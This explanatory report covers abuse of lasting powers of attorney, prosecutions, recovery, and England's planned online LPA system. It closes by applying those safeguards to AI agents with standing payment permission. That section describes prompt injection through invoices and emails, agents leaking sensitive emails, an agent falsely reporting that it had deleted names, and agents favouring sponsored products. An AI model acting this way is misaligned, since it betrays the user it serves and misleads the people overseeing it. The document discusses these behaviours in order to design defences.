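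American prosecutors rely mainly on state laws. Florida's offence of exploiting an elderly person or disabled adult covers an attorney whose breach of fiduciary duty results in an unauthorised transfer of property. The offence is a first-degree felony if the property is worth $50,000 or more. Naming attorneys in the statute removes any argument about whether they hold a position of trust. The prosecution still has to show that the transfer was unauthorised, which is harder if the power of attorney allows gifts and the principal can no longer explain what they wanted.

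Both countries have had successful prosecutions, though the best known are hardly typical. David Barton, who owned a care home in Southport, befriended wealthy, childless residents, gained control of their finances, partly through powers of attorney, and took more than £4 million. His defence was that the residents had paid him willingly. A jury convicted him in 2018 of offences including fraud and theft, and the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions in *R v Barton and Booth* (2020). The number of victims helped the prosecution, since it is much harder to believe that several residents each gave the owner of their care home a fortune out of gratitude than that one did.

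In New York, Anthony Marshall managed the money of his mother, the philanthropist Brooke Astor, under a power of attorney. In 2006 his son Philip asked a court to appoint a different guardian for her, and the dispute led to a criminal investigation. A jury convicted Marshall of grand larceny in 2009, chiefly for giving himself a backdated pay rise of about $1 million. The trial lasted months, and some of Astor's famous friends testified about her mental decline. Few victims have so many witnesses or lose enough money to justify that much of a prosecutor's time.

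Wilson (2026), in *GTA man acting as 95-year-old's Power of Attorney accused of stealing $900K*, reports that police in Ontario have charged a man with fraud, alleging that he moved $900,000 of a 95-year-old's money into his personal account. A direct transfer is easier to trace because bank records can show where the money went, but the prosecution will still have to prove that he took it dishonestly.

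Most suspected abuse never reaches trial. In the London borough that Dalley and colleagues studied, only 5% of concluded cases about financial risk involved any police action, although the council found the concerns at least partly justified in a third of them. Five of the 34 Court of Protection cases they examined showed signs of police involvement, mostly because relatives had accused each other, and the police did not pursue those allegations. Officers told the researchers that the evidence often fell short of the required standard, or that the Home Office and others had set different priorities. Both explanations are believable, but those priorities can also weaken the evidence if they lead police not to collect it.

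More recent police figures suggest that powers of attorney deserve a higher priority. Report Fraud's *Trusted family members, friends, and carers stole £51 million from pensioners* covers 2025 to 2026 and comes from the City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally. The £51 million is what people aged 70 and over reported losing to every kind of abuse of position, including carers stealing bank cards. Across all ages, there were 764 reports of misused powers of attorney, with losses of £34.6 million. These averaged about £45,000 each, compared with £19,000 for other reports of abuse of position. They made up a fifth of all abuse of position reports and more than a third of the money reported lost. These are allegations, and a few very large ones may have raised the average.

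### Getting the money back

The OPG can neither recover a principal's money nor prosecute. Dalley and colleagues found that the civil courts were the main route to recovery, and that abusers generally faced few consequences beyond losing their authority. Cancelling the power stops the attorney from taking more but does not return what was already taken. The deputy who takes over must decide whether to demand repayment, negotiate or sue.

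There appears to be no published figure for the share of lost money that principals get back. Council records from 2013 to 2015 did not show how often victims of financial abuse obtained redress, and Keilitz and colleagues found that most American criminal justice agencies did not count crimes involving powers of attorney separately. Because there are only a few hundred court actions a year, a study could follow every case in which the Court of Protection removed an attorney for financial misconduct, and record the sum lost and the sum recovered after five years.

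The law gives a deputy several ways to recover money. A court can order an attorney to repay what they took, or it can set aside a gift they obtained by undue influence. If a son used his mother's savings to buy a flat, she may be able to claim the flat, including any increase in its value. If he spent them on holidays or gambling, she has only a claim against him personally, because an attorney, unlike a deputy, is not covered by an insurer's bond.

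Suing may cost more than the claim is worth. Suppose a son took £45,000 from his mother, and her deputy expects a case against him to cost £20,000 that she will not get back. If the deputy has an 80% chance of winning, but the son could pay only half of what he owes, the claim is worth £18,000 on average, which is less than the costs. If the son owned a house that could be sold to pay the full debt, the claim would be worth £36,000. The deputy would be spending the mother's money on the case, so it can be sensible not to sue, even though the son keeps what he stole.

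Criminal courts can order an offender to compensate the victim, which spares the family the cost of suing. But they can do this only after a conviction, and the order is no easier to collect than a civil judgment if the offender has nothing left.

Many civil claims in England must start within six years, but the period does not normally run against a person who already lacked capacity when the loss occurred. The evidence can disappear sooner. Banks do not keep every record indefinitely, a neighbour who saw a son take the bank card may move away, and the principal may no longer remember whether she agreed.

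Many claims therefore begin after the principal's death, when an executor reads the account statements. The executor can sue on behalf of the estate, unless the executor is the attorney who took the money. The other heirs would then have to ask a court to replace him, at their own expense and risk. If he is also the only heir, other relatives may have no reason to object, though an unpaid care home could still claim against the estate.

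Death can make recovery easier if the thief is due to inherit. Suppose a mother had £200,000, her son took £60,000 as her attorney, and her will divides everything equally between him and his sister. If nobody discovers the theft, each inherits £70,000, and he ends up with £130,000. If the executor treats the £60,000 as a debt he owes the estate, each child is entitled to £100,000. His sister receives £100,000 in cash and he receives £40,000, so nobody has to find the stolen money or force him to sell anything. The sister gets her full share, but their mother may have spent her last years in a cheaper care home because the money was gone.

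## 2021 to 2026: putting England's lasting powers online

Recovering stolen money is slow and often fails, so it is better to stop a bad LPA before anyone can use it. Since 2021 the Ministry of Justice has been planning an online system meant to do this and to reduce paperwork for honest families. Parliament passed the main legislation in 2023, but people in England and Wales still have to sign LPAs on paper.

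### Nineteen million sheets of paper

Principals have been able to fill in the form on the OPG's website since 2013, but they must then print it, collect everyone's signatures in the right order and post it. The Ministry of Justice calculated that the OPG received about 19 million sheets of paper in 2019/20 and sent out a similar number. About 15% of that year's LPAs, or 140,000, contained errors that made them imperfect or invalid. That 15% includes forms the applicant could correct, which probably explains why it is far above more recent rejection rates.

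Mistakes in signing and witnessing caused 74% of the imperfect LPAs and 59% of the invalid ones. During the pandemic, some people left a signed form in a hallway for a neighbour to sign as witness, although the neighbour had not seen anyone sign it. A website could easily reject signatures made in the wrong order, but it would struggle to detect that a witness had not watched the signing.

A more serious fault is that the OPG does not check anybody's identity. The ministry separated three questions: whether the principal is who they claim to be, whether they signed, and whether they understood the LPA and agreed to it freely. The witness deals with the signature and the certificate provider with understanding and consent, but nobody has to establish who the principal is. The witness need not know the principal or even what the document is. In an online survey, 49% of principals described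 the witness's job wrongly, and 42% thought the certificate provider was there as a witness.

### What the ministry kept and dropped

The ministry consulted the public from July to October 2021 and received 313 responses. The Ministry of Justice published its decisions in May 2022.

| Proposal | Responses | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish witnesses | 69% negative | Rejected |
| Allow witnessing by video | 58% negative | Not pursued |
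| Replace the witness with a digital record | 45% negative, 27% positive | Investigate further |
| Send every LPA for registration as soon as people have signed it | 54% expected a positive effect | Left open |
| Check identities | 88% wanted checks on principals, 82% on attorneys, 65% on certifiers | Check principals and certifiers; attorneys left open |
| Send all objections to the OPG first | 80% positive | Accepted |
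| Create an urgent service | 52% saw no benefit, 38% said they would need it | Rejected |

Individual professionals, most of them solicitors, sent 132 of the responses, and at least 37 came from a campaign that professionals had organised, so these percentages do not measure public opinion. The law firm Wedlake Bell, in *Modernising lasting powers of attorney*, called some of the proposals "fairly radical in scope", beginning with the removal of witnesses. Among members of the public, 38% were positive about a digital replacement and 23% were negative, while 62% of professionals were negative.

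The Court of Protection Bar Association gave the best evidence about witnesses. Its working group had rarely known a court to ask a witness for evidence when an LPA was in dispute. Courts more often turned to the certificate provider. That supports the ministry's plan to have the certificate provider watch the principal sign, which would also mean one fewer person to find.

The ministry rejected several stronger safeguards. It would not go back to requiring principals to name people to be notified, because isolated principals had struggled to name any. It also refused to check attorneys for criminal convictions, arguing that people are entitled to make unwise choices and that the OPG is "not the arbiter of who can have" an LPA. This is a good reason not to let officials veto an attorney, but a weaker reason not to tell a principal that the nephew she has chosen was jailed for fraud and let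 her decide. Such a check would have to respect the law on spent convictions.

Some respondents wanted attorneys to provide a bond, as deputies do. The ministry objected that about 485,000 principals a year would have to buy bonds from a handful of companies, and that some could not afford them. It promised to give principals more information about bonds instead.

### What the 2023 Act changes

The Conservative MP Stephen Metcalfe introduced the legislation as a private member's bill, which became the *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* on 18 September that year. The Ministry of Justice's *Powers of Attorney Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023) set out how the bill would let people make an LPA online, on paper or using both.

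Under the Act, only the principal can apply for registration. At present an attorney can apply too, even after the principal has lost capacity. The change would stop a son from applying in his own name to register his mother's LPA. The drawback is that if she signs an LPA but loses capacity to dementia before registering it, an honest son could no longer register it for her. In the consultation, 28% of respondents said they would delay registration or support people who would, mostly so that the principal could still change the document.

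The principal could apply before everyone had signed, and regulations could require the OPG to coordinate the remaining signatures. The OPG would also write to the people the principal wants notified, so the bus driver's daughter would no longer be responsible for posting the letter to his sister.

Regulations can require identity checks on anyone named in the LPA or taking part in the application, including attorneys and their replacements. The ministry hesitated over checking attorneys because banks already verify attorneys' identities when they use the power. If someone fails a required check, the OPG must refuse registration unless the Court of Protection directs otherwise.

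The new rules on objections may matter more. At present, a sister who suspects that someone pressured the bus driver must start a court case. Under the schedule to the *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, she would send her objection to the OPG, which could register the LPA if satisfied that no evidence reasonably supported her. Otherwise the principal or an attorney would have to ask the court to allow registration. This helps a worried relative who can't afford a lawyer, but a spiteful brother with one plausible hospital letter could also force an honest family into court.

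People not named in the LPA could also object once the principal has told the OPG that they intend to apply. But the OPG would notify only the principal, the attorneys and the named people. Since most LPAs name nobody to notify, many people with this new right would never hear of the application. The ministry had also considered letting councils and the police lodge a warning before a vulnerable person starts an LPA, but the Act's rule on outside objections does not cover such warnings.

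The Act also removes the principal's right to block registration simply by objecting. A father whose daughter has applied in his name may need that right, though it seems redundant if only the principal can apply. The ministry wants to keep a waiting period in which principals can change their minds. The regulations should let the father withdraw the application as easily as he could have objected, without having to prove anything against his daughter.

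Almost none of this is in force. Section 2 of the *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* has allowed chartered legal executives to certify copies of powers of attorney since 18 November 2023. In mid-2026, the official text still marked the whole schedule on LPAs as prospective. In July 2026, the Office of the Public Guardian said it was still working with the ministry on the service's design and the legislative changes needed "to begin live testing".

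### Access codes and electronic proof

Since mid-2020, the OPG's "Use a lasting power of attorney" service has let a principal or attorney create an access code and give it to a bank. The bank enters the code to see the current record of the LPA online, so the attorney need not post the original document and risk losing it. The OPG did not need a new Act to introduce the service.

Users had added about 125,000 LPAs to the service by May 2021. Satisfaction was 90.9% then and 85% in 2025 to 2026, which suggests that the service is convenient, but these figures don't measure theft. The online record doesn't always contain enough information, and in 2022 some banks still needed the paper LPA or a certified copy.

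Under the 2023 Act, the register entry for an electronically registered LPA would itself be sufficient proof of the document's contents anywhere in the United Kingdom. In a committee debate recorded by UK Parliament, Metcalfe said physical proof would remain available to people who need it.

When a principal has dismissed an attorney, a current record is much safer than a certified copy, provided the OPG has already processed the revocation. A bank that checks the record only once could still miss a later revocation.

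### Four attacks on an online LPA

A lodger who wants control of a widow's savings can forge her signature on the paper forms, name himself as attorney and apply in her name. Before registration, the OPG writes to him, as the attorney. It writes to the widow only afterwards, at a house where he can collect the post. An identity check that compares the applicant's face with the widow's passport photograph should stop him, but one that asks only for her passport number would not.

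He might instead try any route open to people without a passport. The ministry has suggested interviewing someone who can vouch for the principal, as with some passport applications. The lodger could ask a friend to vouch that an accomplice of the widow's age is the widow. The interviewer would therefore need to find out how the friend knows the widow, and the OPG would need to apply the same standard to paper applications.

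The bus driver's daughter can get through the identity check without an impostor. She can set up her father's account with an email address she controls, type his answers and hold up the phone while it matches his face to his driving licence. He passes because he is the principal. One version of the ministry's digital witness would record the time, location and device used for each signature. That record might look suspicious if the father's, certifier's and attorney's signatures all came from one phone within ten minutes, but a family sharing a tablet could produce a similar record.

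Anyone who doesn't speak to the donor alone is unlikely to discover the pressure. Respondents worried that witnessing by video would make coercion easier, and their worry was justified because a relative can stand out of the camera's view. Requiring the certifier to be in the room would help. So would a fixed set of questions and a way to report doubts directly to the OPG, both of which the ministry has considered. None of these measures would end pressure that continues at home.

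Identity checks work better against a forged certificate. A son who invented a neighbour as certifier would need someone to pass the check as that neighbour, and if he used a real neighbour's name, she would have to pass it herself. The checks would not stop a real friend who signs after asking one question, as in KA's case. They might also have missed Robert Cornford, the will writer with a fraud conviction, because he had changed his name and could presumably have shown genuine papers in the new one.

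Even if everyone was honest at the signing, the principal's son could start stealing from her eight years later. Every identity check would still be correct, and the bank could use an access code to confirm that he is her attorney. Many of the misconduct complaints that Professional Adviser reported could have followed a valid signing.

When an attorney uses the online service to create an access code for a bank, it shows that he is about to start acting. The OPG could then notify someone the principal had chosen, much as the Australian Law Reform Commission suggested, though the ministry has not proposed this in the Act. Notification would work only if banks stopped accepting paper copies from attorneys who could use a code, and the person notified would still have to ask what the money was for.

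Identity checks can stop only those abusive LPAs that rely on impostors or invented certifiers, and there appears to be no published figure for how many do. In 2021 the ministry could not put a monetary value on the effects of its proposals, partly because the design was unsettled and some data did not exist. It also accepted that some abusive LPAs would "slip through the net", since the evidence often emerges only after registration. Singapore moved most of its powers online in November 2022, so comparing the number of impostor cases there before and after that date would be a useful test.

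### People without a passport or a computer

Age UK, the Older People's Commissioner for Wales and the Law Society were among the organisations that responded to the consultation, though the ministry's summary does not say which of them raised each concern. The most common concern about equality was that making an LPA online would leave older people more vulnerable to abuse, but the solicitors' campaign inflated the number of responses that raised it. Other respondents feared that people without internet access or familiar identity documents would be shut out.

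The government's main reply is that people will still be able to make a lasting power of attorney on paper. The Independent's *Plans to modernise creation of lasting powers of attorney clear Commons* describes this as a government commitment, but the Act does not guarantee it. If ministers keep the promise, it should largely answer the concern about internet access. It does much less about coercion, because a daughter who is pressuring her father can choose whichever method suits her.

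Applying on paper won't help someone who lacks identity documents either, since the ministry intends to check identity for both paper and online applications. A 90-year-old care home resident may have an expired passport and no driving licence. Respondents strongly preferred fixed rules to letting officials decide case by case, and the ministry agreed, partly to avoid bias. The list of acceptable evidence therefore matters a great deal, because someone who can't satisfy it would need a court's permission to register. If 1% of the 1,589,500 applications in 2025 to 2026 had failed in this way, nearly 16,000 would have ended up in court or been abandoned. The OPG could avoid most of those failures by accepting a wide range of documents and sending someone to meet people who have none.

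## From 2025: applying these safeguards to AI agents with standing permission

People have begun to give AI agents the kind of authority over their money that an LPA gives a relative. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal such as "keep my bills paid", works out the steps and carries them out through email, websites and bank accounts.

Suppose a woman of 76 connects an AI agent to her email and current account, and allows it to pay bills and move up to £2,000 a month in total. She sets no end date, so this is a standing grant, which lets the agent act repeatedly without fresh approval until she withdraws permission. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci's draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a digital identity standards group, warns that such grants accumulate and outlive the tasks and relationships that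 justified them.

Her grant resembles a durable power of attorney. It covers almost any payment within the limit, and she will probably stop checking each one once the agent has worked well for a few months. The bank sees a valid credential and can't tell whether she would approve a particular payment. If her usual bills come to £1,400 a month, she could lose another £600 a month, or £7,200 a year, to fraud or mistakes without exceeding the limit.

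Software cannot be an attorney under a lasting power of attorney, because the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows only adults or, for property and financial affairs, trust corporations to be appointed.

### Credentials that name the agent

The simplest way to let an agent spend money is to give it a card number and tell it to keep to a budget. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue that this limit depends on the agent following instructions and resisting attack. They propose a credential that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. It would use extensions to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people sign in to one service with their account on another.

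The woman would sign in to an identity provider, such as Google, and register the agent there. She would then sign a delegation token, a digital file that links her identity to the agent's and can set out what the agent may do. The token should specify when it expires or where a bank can check whether she has revoked it. It can also include an address for recording the agent's actions. When the agent requested a payment, the bank would check the token's signature, both identities and any limits set out in the token.

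South and colleagues propose turning a user's plain-language limits into rules that ordinary software enforces, so the limits don't depend on the agent interpreting them correctly. If a user typed "pay my household bills and nobody new", a language model could turn this into a list of six approved payees for her to correct and confirm. A scammer who fooled the agent still couldn't get it to pay anyone else. South and colleagues acknowledge that the user might miss an error in the list, and that the identity provider could track which services her agent uses.

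Payment companies are working on similar limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign a "mandate" before an agent buys something. The mandate can set a maximum price and other conditions. It gives the seller and the bank better evidence of what the user authorised, but it doesn't prove that she understood what she signed.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) also prefer technical limits to legal penalties. They use the law of agency to identify harms to avoid, then look for ways software can prevent them. They rely heavily on the API, the set of requests that one computer system accepts from another. If the bank's API rejects any request that would take the month's total above £2,000, the agent cannot overspend, whatever it has concluded about her wishes.

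This is an advantage over a general power of attorney, but a spending cap does not stop a payment within the limit, such as £500 to a plumber who never came. Desai and Riedl also found that computer science has no equivalent of a legal agent's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. They want developers to include these duties when training AI agents.

### How often people approve without looking

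The woman could instead require the agent to ask her before every payment. Recent evidence suggests she would soon stop reading the requests, although most of that evidence comes from programmers approving computer commands rather than payments.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure means little by itself. The company commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

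Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had none of their own files at risk. People might be more careful with their own money. Even so, the testers refused less often as a session went on, which is a bad sign for an agent that asks about every gas bill. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

Programmers' accounts of their own habits are consistent with this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figures may be worse.

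Many users turn off approval requests. New users let the programming agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to an Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had turned on automatic approval.

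*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. Someone who clicks one to dismiss an interruption has granted standing permission, perhaps without realising it.

The evidence closest to household payments comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

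People who decided case by case blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, while those who set rules blocked 40%. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when asked. For example, 61% of those asked about adding $12 of unrequested travel insurance approved it, compared with 35% of the case-by-case group.

The sums were small and imaginary, and Yan recruited some of the rules group later without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The study still suggests that the woman should set firm limits wherever she can and reserve "ask me" for a few unusual payments.

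### The bill-paying agent under each safeguard

Some of the safeguards below appear in the proposals by Bucci and by South and colleagues. Applying the interview, the register, the notice to a relative and the yearly report to software is an inference from how those safeguards have worked with human attorneys.

Someone from the bank could interview the woman when she grants permission, as a certificate provider does for an LPA, and ask whom the agent can pay and how she would stop it. If her grandson wasn't present, the interview might reveal that he had set up the agent for his own use. The review that South and colleagues suggest would catch a mistake in the rules but not pressure from the grandson. An interview also can't cover later changes to the software. An attorney may change over eight years but is still the person she chose, whereas the company that provides the agent can replace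 the model behind it overnight.

A register of live grants would help her find permissions she had forgotten, such as one for a budgeting app she last opened three years ago. Bucci also warns that separate grants can add up to more authority than anyone intended. If she had approved three agents with a monthly limit of £2,000 each, they could move £6,000 a month. Her bank could keep the register private and show her when each agent last acted, whereas the English register of LPAs can't show when an attorney last acted. The bank's register would not show whether an agent was spending her money properly.

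She could also have the bank alert her daughter. If the daughter heard about every payment, she would probably become as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. An alert only when the agent pays somebody new or pays more than £500 would give her a reason to look. She might recognise that the £900 roofing invoice is false, because she knows her mother lives in a ground-floor flat. The alert would be more useful if the bank held the payment until the next day. But it would not help if the daughter was misusing the agent herself, or if the woman had nobody to name.

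Software can produce periodic accounts much more cheaply than people can. An agent could match every payment to an invoice and send the woman a one-page summary each month. If somebody read it, the summary would reveal a bill paid twice or a subscription nobody uses.

The list of payments should come from the bank, because an agent's report of its own actions can be wrong. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names when they were still in the text it was working from. The paper also cites research showing that a model's explanation of a decision may not reflect how it reached it. A bank record is good evidence of where the £900 went, but the agent's stated reason for sending it is much weaker evidence.

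The bank's checks would be the most reliable barrier to large losses. The bank could enforce the £2,000 cap, the list of payees and a short delay for new payees before any money left the account. These checks would miss an inflated bill from a company already on the list.

Banks and websites might also refuse all agents, either for security or to protect their own business. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes requiring them to admit agents that meet verifiable standards, including clear authorisation, audit records and a way for the user to revoke access, while letting them refuse others. The American model Act sets a similar rule for banks presented with notarised powers of attorney. Zhang and Xu support their proposal with an economic model and simulations, so it remains to be tested against actual fraud.

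An LPA does not lapse with age, but a token could expire every three months, which would limit how long a problem could last. If the agent began misdirecting the spare £600 a month just after she renewed the token, she would lose £1,800 before the next renewal. Expiry would not protect her if she renewed without checking, and if she was in hospital on the expiry date, her bills might go unpaid.

Revocation should work better for software than for people. A dismissed attorney can keep showing an old copy of the document, but a bank that checks an AI agent's token before each payment can refuse as soon as it learns the token has been revoked. A payment already under way might still go through, and Bucci accepts that no system can entirely prevent this.

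### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI agent has no expected inheritance, gambling debts or resentment of siblings, so the sense of entitlement that researchers found in families where exploitation occurred should not arise. However, the company that provides the agent may have interests of its own. Cheong and colleagues warn that people are likely to overlook this because the word "agent" suggests someone who acts for them alone.

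An AI agent's behaviour depends not only on the user's instructions but also on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it and the developer who built the product. Cheong and colleagues cite tests in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. They want companies to state plainly that their agents are not fiduciaries and that users may have no clear remedy if something goes wrong.

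Suppose the provider earns a commission from an energy supplier, and the agent moves the woman to a tariff that costs £15 a month more than the cheapest one. Her daughter would see an ordinary energy bill. If the same thing happened to a million customers, they would lose £180 million a year. The safeguards against dishonest attorneys are designed to detect a suspicious payment in one person's account. A regulator could find this kind of loss only by comparing the choices an agent made for many customers.

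Fraudsters can also control an agent by hiding instructions in an invoice or email that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. The agent may follow these instructions as if they came from the user. In one case that Cheong and colleagues cite, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner described a request as urgent. People fall for false invoices too, but a trick that works on one copy of an agent may work on thousands of others at the same time.

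Newer systems resist these attacks much better. Anthropic reports that in an independent evaluation in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models with the automated check switched on. But the testers had designed the attacks against an older model, and criminals can keep adjusting theirs until one works. The bank should therefore enforce the payee list even if the agent has an excellent record.

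An agent works so fast that it could spend the whole £2,000 monthly limit in the first minute of the month, leaving nothing for the care agency. Separate limits for regular bills and for everything else would prevent that.

The woman can't sue the agent, which has no money or reputation to lose. She would have to sue one of the companies behind it, and Cheong and colleagues expect her to struggle to prove which of them caused the loss. They suggest the law could make companies liable for some kinds of harm without proof of fault, or require them to disprove fault when they hold the evidence. South and colleagues mention a case in which Air Canada was held liable for wrong information from its chatbot.

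A company is more likely to be able to repay the money than a son who has gambled it away. If the law required the provider to refund unauthorised payments up to the monthly limit, the woman would have protection similar to a deputy's bond. That comparison is an inference, but it suggests that liability could become an advantage of using AI agents if legislators decided who should pay.

Desai and Riedl agree with Cheong and colleagues that legislators can't simply apply agency law to software, but the two groups differ on how far improved engineering can make up for that. Desai and Riedl are persuasive about limits that a bank can enforce, such as a maximum sum, but Cheong and colleagues are more persuasive about loyalty, because no bank can check whether the agent chose a tariff for the woman's benefit or the provider's. Three of them also worked on the delegation token. They see verified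 identities and records as necessary for accountability, but they don't treat a valid token as a reason to trust the agent.

### When the owner loses capacity

Suppose the woman develops dementia three years after connecting the agent. Her permission would probably end in law, because it is not a durable power. But the token would still work, so the agent would keep paying. Her permission would in effect be durable, although she never chose that.

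Bucci is unusual in addressing this directly. In a draft that draws on durable powers of attorney and guardianship, Bucci argues that a system should check, at the time of each action, whether the person behind a grant can still direct or stop it, and defines five states. The last column below applies these states to the bill-paying agent by inference.

| State | Signs | What the draft requires | The bill-paying agent |
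|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reachable and behaving as usual | Follow current instructions | Pays bills and accepts changes |
| Temporarily unavailable | An expected, limited absence, such as travel | Keep to earlier instructions | Keeps paying within its limits |
| Impaired | Present, but departing from her usual pattern | Allow only what she authorised in advance for this state, and hold new instructions | Pays regular bills but nobody new |
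| Unresponsive | No contact for a sustained period | Transfer authority to the person she designated | Waits for her attorney's instructions |
| Permanently incapacitated | A qualified assessor's finding | Act under a durable power or its equivalent, guided by her earlier wishes | Works under her attorney's supervision |

Under the draft, the system refuses an action by default if it can't confirm that the authority is still valid. The draft allows exceptions where refusing would do more harm, and these should include paying care fees and heating bills.

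The hardest problem is deciding which state she is in. The draft proposes inferring this from behaviour, such as how quickly she responds and whether her habits have changed, but leaves open who should have the authority to decide. A broken wrist or a new phone could change her habits without affecting her capacity. Assigning each person a single state also ignores that someone can have capacity for one decision but not another.

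False alarms could outnumber correct ones. If 200 of 10,000 users become impaired in a year, and the system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it would flag 180 people correctly and 490 wrongly. Nearly three-quarters of those flagged would be capable adults whose new instructions the agent would ignore. The system would also have to monitor all 10,000 people's behaviour continuously.

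A warning sign would therefore be a better reason to narrow the agent's authority than to transfer it. The agent could keep paying the six regular payees while the bank blocked new ones and asked the woman's daughter to visit. The woman should still be able to reduce the limit or stop the agent without proving her capacity, because wrongly stopping payments would usually harm her less than wrongly making them. If she did either, the bank would need to tell her daughter which bills the agent no longer covered.

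Authority should pass to somebody else only through an existing legal process. If the woman had registered an LPA, her attorney could show it to the bank and decide whether to renew the agent's permission. The attorney would then be responsible for supervising the agent. A dishonest attorney could use the agent to steal faster, so the alerts about unusual payments should go to another person. If she had no LPA, somebody would have to apply to become her deputy. In the meantime, the agent could keep paying her regular bills, with its monthly limit cut from £2,000 to £1,400.
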